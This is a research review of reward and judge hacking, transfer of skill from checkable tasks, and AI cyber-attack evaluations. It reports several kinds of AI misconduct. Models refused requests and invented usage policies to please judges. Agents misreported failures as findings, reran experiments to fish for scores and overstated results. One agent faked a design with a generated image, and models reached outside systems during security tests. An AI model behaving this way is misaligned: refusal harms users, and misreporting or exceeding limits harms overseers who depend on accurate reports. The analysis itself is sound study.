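*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly this happens, using school mathematics problems because they have known answers. Wang trained two small models against eight judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. In one typical pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the judge that was easiest to exploit, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

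One answer that fooled the strongest judge added up the pictures drawn by three children. Every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Wang counted a judge as partly fooled once training had raised its error rate 30% of the way from its original level to accepting every wrong answer. This took 13 training steps with the most easily fooled judge and almost 50 with the strongest, or roughly 800 to 3,200 graded answers. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about 5 points, so the judges were the problem in its case, but the smaller model still did not clearly improve. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the exact numbers probably won't carry over to bigger ones.

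In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. Either a weak or a strong judge graded the answers against rubrics, and three leading models checked the grades. In medicine, mistakes soon made up most of the weak judge's new credit. The share of newly credited rubric items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

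A better judge helps a lot, but a second problem remained. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. The checkers were AI models too, but they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

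In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model's grades, then trained other models against those judges. When the judges graded immediately, the larger model's grades for the answers eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, those grades rose very high. The models trained against the reasoning judges had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note confirming that the refusal was correct. One small model that did this beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a popular creative writing benchmark graded by a different judge.

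No expert on writing would have recommended that strategy, yet it scored very well on the benchmark. The search had found something surprising about the judges rather than about writing. Running the reasoning judges also took as many computers as training the models.

Judges can also reject good work. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge tends to reject a certain kind of correct answer, the model it trains learns to refuse questions of that kind, even when it could answer them correctly. Using several judges does not help if they share this flaw. A judge that has learned from experts could therefore accept a fluent mistake and reject a good but surprising strategy like Move 37.

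Testing a judge in advance gives limited assurance that its later grades will be reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human graders 80% of the time on the 15 software projects its developers had used to adjust it, but only 51.9% on all 54 projects. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that a judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may stop being informative as the model in training begins to write different ones.

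Developers have several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's items at each step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. It also has a stronger judge grade the same answers from time to time. A constant gap between the two judges' scores means only that one judge is more generous, but if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Stopping training early also works, but it cuts the search short, and unusual strategies may take the longest to find.

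### Does AI research have good proxies?

Patel believes AI research avoids most of these problems. If it does, AI systems could speed up the development of their successors even while they remain poor at running businesses. His main example of a good proxy is loss on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts writing it has not trained on. The loss on a token is 2 bits if the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half. A program can average the loss over millions of tokens, so the result has little noise, and the measure is hard to cheat as long as the test text stays out of the training data.

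Small experiments of this kind are also easy to repeat. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy where AI agents edit a short program that trains a small language model and keep any change that makes training faster. Every attempt starts from the same file. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the small run is itself a proxy.

Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them, and that Patel had passed over this by saying that AI would automate the data as well. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. Besides held-out loss, he suggests how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, how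 many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

He also argues that a method developed for a narrow measure is often useful elsewhere. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to improve machine translation, and it later proved good at generating text and images. They developed the methods for training reasoning models using school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel cites his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better training data explained more of the progress in text prediction since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from general methods of filtering text and generating artificial examples, which did not require experts in each subject.

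These replies work well for prediction but are weaker for the behaviour that users see. Held-out loss does not measure whether a model's medical advice is sound or whether it should have refused a request. Developers now rely on rubrics and judges to assess those qualities. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

Some researchers who expect rapid progress share part of Wu's concern. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), the journalist 张 summarises a conversation Patel held with three of them in September 2026. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work within three or four years. He thought deciding what people actually want would be the last part of the work left to humans, and said laboratories need large teams because somebody has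 to judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, distinguished research that improves a known score from research whose goal nobody can state beforehand. His example of the second kind was the origin of OpenAI's GPT models. While DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to intuition, and a search for higher game scores would not have led to it.

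## Whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others

Radford's network learned from text on many subjects at once, and its successors can attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. Developers train these models further on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can score the answers. A user can then ask the same model to plan a shop's sales campaign without a simulator of the shop's customers. Missing simulators and slow feedback make it hard to search for strategies inside an open domain, but they matter less if a model can develop the skill on checkable tasks and use it in the open domain.

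If practice at poker raises a model's mathematics scores, skill has transferred between two closed domains. It would be stronger evidence of transfer if practice at poker or mathematics improved the model's work on tasks that no program can score. Even that would not show that the model will find surprising strategies, because a model can become more skilled without doing anything unexpected. A trainee surveyor who passes the professional exam, for example, has become more skilled but probably gave the answers the examiners expected.

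### Language models that practise on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small language models play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. Training made a player's text more likely if the player did better than players in the same seat usually did, and less likely if it did worse. After 400 rounds of training, the researchers tested the models on eight sets of exam questions unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

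| Model | Average score before (%) | After imitating games (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains are large for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models, which had already had such training or had learned to reason from a stronger model, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did, and a game with three cards can't teach much mathematics. Self-play may therefore mostly have taught the base models to use abilities they already had.

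Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, so that habit carried over less well. These figures depend on how accurately another language model recognised the habits.

The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. A model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini went from never winning to winning 62.5% of its games, but its exam scores rose less than with self-play. The researchers conclude that a model has to reason to beat an opponent that keeps improving, but can beat a fixed one by learning a few tricks. These results are some evidence against the view that any extra training would have raised exam scores as much.

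*Stratagem* (2026) is one of two later projects that changed what the models learn from. It points out that a reward for winning cannot separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. It therefore adds a reward for abstract reasoning, and reports substantial gains, especially on competition mathematics. But the added reward is a proxy, since something has to decide which reasoning counts as abstract.

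*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method closer to AlphaZero's. A search ranks the possible moves in a game and follows their consequences, and a language model learns from the results. This raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. The training helped only when the model could turn the ranked moves into decisions, and longer chains of reasoning were not enough by themselves. When the model could reason at length before answering, its mathematics scores were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve.

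A program can check the answers to all of these exam questions. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares training on games, mathematics and code from the same starting model, but it too measures transfer with automatically scored reasoning problems.

The largest models now do well in games whose rules they have to work out themselves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on it. The paper also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as finding that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

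Strong human players still win more often than general models in longer games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Within six months, the best general models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. On the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a great deal about it. On the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, while top players win about 95%. General models can evidently learn new rules quickly, but these results give no reason to think they have found strategies that the best players missed.

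### From mathematics to other subjects

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that models trained only on mathematics problems also improved on science questions and short programming tasks. Several of the gains were small, and the tests, like the mathematics problems, had fixed answers.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an active debate over how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others, and over whether the training lets models solve problems they previously could not. It argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled. Its experiments train two mid-sized models by trial and error on 48,000 mathematics problems, then test them on mathematics, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Other copies of the models learn by imitating worked solutions, which helps separate the effect of trial and error from the effect of seeing more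 mathematics.

The second question matters more for surprising strategies. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post about training on automatically checked answers, gives particular weight to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The paper compares models before and after such training, allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained model does better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original model catches up and often solves more of the problems.

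Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves an ordinary problem 5% of the time and a second problem 0.2% of the time, using an odd method. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% but lowers it to zero on the second, because the odd method almost never earned a reward. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 1,000 attempts at each, though, the original model will almost certainly solve the first and has an 86% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

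Training of this kind can therefore lower the prior probability that a model assigns to an unusual idea that would have worked. A developer who wants surprising strategies from a language model may need something like the noise that AlphaZero's designers added to its priors. However, the finding comes from models much weaker than today's. AI has since settled conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades, so training on checkable tasks clearly does not limit the best models to routine answers in mathematics.

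### Ideas that no program can score

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a test in which language models proposed research ideas based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. 6,749 researchers who had written those papers rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. Models trained to reason before answering covered a wider range of ideas than models that answer immediately, which kept producing similar ones.

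Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, so these models' wider range may be a case of skill carrying over to an open domain. This is only a hint, because reasoning models also differ from the others in ways besides this training. No model of either kind spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect. Human scientists propose them more freely.

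The ratings can't show whether any idea was a surprising strategy. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Automated judges' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model that Evans and his co-workers trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27%, but it presumably has the same bias against strange ideas. Someone would have to carry out some of the low-rated ideas to find out which work.

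### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without help.

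*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

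The November round included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

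Those habits are the opposite of what made search in Go succeed. A model that keeps its first attempt has tried only one option, and if it overrates its own work, it would choose badly among several. Developers can partly compensate by running the model many times and adding a separate critic, but the critic has to recognise a good unusual answer, which is hard when nobody can check the result quickly.

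### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. People compare each result with the work of the professional who originally did the project. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

The index has 240 projects, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In October 2025, the best agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2.

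Part of this rise comes from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour and little relevant software, while those in the Center for AI Safety's later tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a critic that sent poor work back for revision. The later models were also better. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round, though it had a larger budget per project.

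The projects have no simple automatic score, so the rise shows that AI is improving at work that is hard to check. It is weaker evidence that skill carries over from checkable tasks, because outsiders don't know how much the companies trained their models on similar projects. Brand and Burnham add that the agent receives one complete brief with all the files it needs, whereas employees often have to find out what the client wants and fit the work into a company's wider plans.

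A higher automation rate also doesn't measure surprise. If a client asks for an engagement ring with a different stone, a competent copy of the usual approach counts as much as an ingenious new one. The Center for AI Safety does describe one unconventional method, in which GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model of a redesigned bathroom, then used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the bathroom model and inspect it. An automated judge calibrated on older AI models put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human judges had put it at 6.3%.

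In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI, gave Fable 5.2 a looser brief, asking for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. In one attempt, the model made a video with a twist ending, which he thought showed creativity and roughly the skill of a human expert. He also found that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these weaknesses have become harder to describe. The twist is better evidence of originality than a correct floor plan would be, but it is one example, and no expert had said beforehand that such an ending would fail.

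### Tests of new ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test of originality. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a language model. Each could use 3,000 hours on a graphics processor but had no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this method, and neither model had seen it.

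GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. It appeared to do this by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports overstated how new and useful the methods were.

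Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training also failed to match it, so models struggled both to come up with an idea and to carry it out. The comparison is demanding, though, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers with the same computing time would also have failed to invent something as good. The test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

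A larger experiment had similar results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories that spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. People chose the topics and supplied the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most of the studies examined small language models, so the agents could check results by running code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and that the agents still needed human guidance.

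These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that originality appears wherever a program can check the answer, because both experiments concerned AI research, where results can be scored. They fit better with the mathematical discoveries once noise and limited computing time are considered. A correct proof is conclusive, but a small gain in a training run may be luck, and 3,000 hours of computing time allows only a limited number of runs.

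### A lag or a lasting difference

Patel thinks the weaker skills of current models are lagging behind the stronger ones. He says GPT-6 is narrow but does practically everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI to become very good at AI research first, and then to produce as much progress in a single year as separated those two models. He forecasts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This could happen even if skill at mathematics doesn't turn directly into skill at business, because AI researchers, human or artificial, could find better ways for models to learn, and the improved models could then learn business from fewer examples.

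Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He mainly doubts whether AI systems can keep speeding up their own development with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the same chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

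Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the sales platform Steam during 2027. If he is right about that date and about when AI will be able to do all human work, AI could master games more than a decade before it can do all that work. The difference between kinds of task would then matter to people making decisions in those years, even if AI can eventually do every task.

*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) makes a stronger case for a lasting difference. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but he does not think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. He expects good ideas to become more valuable as the engineering gets easier.

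In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes how such a difference could persist. Models might become extremely good at everything that people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, but those skills might not carry over fully to other tasks (a "sim-to-real gap"). He thinks this is unlikely because training by trial and error already produces some general improvement. In the same conversation, John Schulman says that progress may keep stalling on tasks where models have poor judgement or can't check their own work.

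The evidence so far favours the view that competence carries over to other tasks after a lag. The number of freelance projects that models could complete rose from six to about 99 in 13 months, which is hard to explain if models improve only where a program can score them. The evidence on surprising strategies is thinner and less encouraging, and comes mostly from models that have already been replaced. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test of new training methods. If later models come steadily closer to matching human inventions they have never seen, originality is probably lagging behind competence. If their share of the gains stays near 15% while they complete most of the freelance projects, Lambert's view will look more likely.

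## Cyber operations: the open domain most like a game

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into a computer network and do something there, such as copy secret files. Criminals and spies run such operations, and companies pay testers to run them first and report the weaknesses. The domain is open because an attacker does not know in advance what a network contains or how the people guarding it will react. But much of the work is making software do things it was not meant to do, and software is easier to practise on than a patient or a market.

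### Practising on copies

A copy of a program behaves almost exactly like the original if it has the same version and settings, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the copy can expect to exploit it in the original. The sim-to-real gap is much smaller than in robotics. Nobody can list every input that a program might receive, but a language model can write any command, just as it can write any step of a proof.

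An engineer can also save the state of a whole simulated network, let a model attack it, easily restore it afterwards, and run many copies at once, which makes the work highly grindable in Patel's terms.

Success in cyber operations is often binary. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common exercise for human hackers, a model must retrieve hidden text from a protected system, and a model that produces the text has evidently got in.

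Even this kind of score can count some unexpected successes as failures. In CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 old software flaws, the model gets a description of a flaw and must use that flaw to crash the program. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, a crash counts only if it does not also happen on the repaired version of the program. A model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit, although a real attacker would not care which flaw it was. According to Anthropic, leading models cause a crash of some kind more than 95% of the time.

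### What changes on a live network

An attacker outside a company can copy the common programs it uses, but not how its staff have set them up. The attacker has to explore the network to learn the configuration, and the defenders may notice. They can then change passwords, disconnect machines or close the attacker's route, so the network may change in response while the attack is still under way.

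Failure also costs more than computing time. Suppose that each attempt to get in works 1% of the time. On a copy that resets for free, 460 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that on the live network every failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

where p is the chance that an attempt works and d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. The result is about 17%, however patient the attacker is.

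If practising on a good copy raises p from 1% to 50%, the chance of getting in rises from 17% to 95%. Having many possible targets also helps. A criminal who is content to rob any one of ten similar companies has an 84% chance of getting into at least one, even without practice, provided the companies do not warn one another. A spy who needs the files of one particular company has only a 17% chance without practice. The domain is therefore more like a game for attackers who don't mind whom they attack.

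### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small company. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in 9 stages, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

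In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A stronger version soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

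The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the models to find, which let them give credit for partial progress. Because a model could finish the range by following that route, the result is good evidence of skill but poor evidence that models find strategies people didn't expect.

A sudden run of complete attacks doesn't require a new idea either. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 72%. Models can often recover, so the completion rate rises less steeply in practice, but modest gains in reliability can still look like a leap when assessors count only complete attacks.

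The Last Ones was also an easier target than a defended live network, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw in software from the skill of exploiting a known flaw to make the software do something its owner forbids. The debate had often treated the two as one skill.

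Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of skill at exploiting flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

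The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples.

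The curl project, whose widely used code transfers data between computers, was a hard test for Mythos Preview because people and earlier AI tools had already searched the code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. In the terms used for games, most software has a lot of headroom for a patient searcher, but curl apparently has little left.

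Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in the project, rated the model equal to elite human researchers but said it had not uncovered entirely new classes of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies that also took part, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. These combinations resemble Move 37 more than a single overlooked bug does, because a reviewer who judges each flaw separately may reasonably dismiss all of them.

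The two skills also support each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, much as a formal check settles whether a proof is valid. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves a lot of time for the people who repair the software.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and its designers did not plant a route into it. They gave the models a goal and left them to discover how to reach it.

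AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results for three OpenAI models, which worked without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

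Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in 12 runs. If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all the runs took place on one network, so we can infer little from them about how often the model would succeed on others.

The price also matters for discovery. At $168 an attempt, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on copies of a network. A strategy that works once in a thousand tries would probably turn up several times.

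Several features of the test made it easier than a real operation. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network is simpler to search but also has fewer ways in.

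A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed, so the error did not make the range easy. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

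AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that passes a range may be capable of more than the range requires.

### What kind of surprise it was

The models could have surprised Zero Energy's builders by inventing a new type of attack, combining known steps in a new way, or carrying out known steps sooner than anyone expected.

The timing surprised AISI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Progress had already outpaced its forecasts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 5.9 times a year instead of 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

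A new combination of steps is also likely. Experts had studied how an attacker might get through Zero Energy and reviewed its security, and would presumably have closed any complete route they noticed. The setup error weakens this inference, because the route may have depended on access that the reviewers did not know the models would have. But real companies make setup errors too, and much of an attacker's job is finding what the designers overlooked.

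The main evidence for a new type of attack is how the two Astra models worked. AISI describes "original and experimental security research", in which the models tested their own ideas about the network and made or fixed the tools they needed. AISI had never seen a model do this in one of its ranges, but human experts also work by forming and testing hypotheses. Original research can still lead to an attack that exploits a familiar kind of flaw. The attack on structured lattices described earlier, which relies on a new quantum algorithm, is a stronger candidate for a new type of idea.

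A fairly simple test could show how surprising the route was. Researchers could mix the models' successful plans with plausible plans that fail, then ask experts who do not know the results how likely each plan is to work. If the experts rated the successful plans as unlikely to work, the plans would be surprising strategies in the same sense as Move 37. If they rated them highly, the models would have done something that experts understood but had not taken the time to do.

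The difference between the kind of attack and its date matters for the anticipation claim, because assessors anticipated the kind of ability in time to test for it, but AISI misjudged when it would arrive. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It had therefore put original attacks on its list without knowing what they would be, like the assessors in the drug example who wrote "may find new uses for existing drugs". AISI had likewise built a test that a model could pass by any successful route.

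They could do this because a model can try anything in a copy of a network without doing harm, as long as the copy is contained. But Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that developers have disclosed cases in which models reached outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

### What real attackers have done

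Reported attacks have been much less original. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but it also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

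Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, makes a similar point in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. He warns that an unprecedented rise in incidents is coming because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Defenders are also finding more flaws. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

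These reports are good evidence about what most companies face now, but weaker evidence about what the best models could do, partly because criminals were mostly using models less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers also have no reason to look for a new strategy while old ones still work, just as a Go program plays the usual corner sequence when it is good enough. The NCSC can also describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and an unexpected attack may be harder to notice.

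The distinction hardly matters to a company that has neglected its updates and passwords, because it would lose its files to a fast, familiar attack before anyone needed a clever one. It matters more to organisations that have already done the basics, such as banks and government departments, because they rely on attackers not finding routes that their own experts missed.

### Networks that fight back

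The best evidence on active defence comes from weaker models. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked simulated networks of up to about 30 machines. Their success rate ranged from 41% to 100% across tests when nobody responded, and fell to between 0% and 55% when other AI agents defended the networks. Attackers that moved between machines always used login details to do so. The defenders' ability to monitor the network mattered most.

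A drop of that size suggests that Zero Energy would have been much harder with a security team watching. It is unclear how much harder, because the strongest attacker in the experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed only half of The Last Ones on average. The AI defenders made some of the same mistakes as human teams, so a good human team might do better or just be slower.

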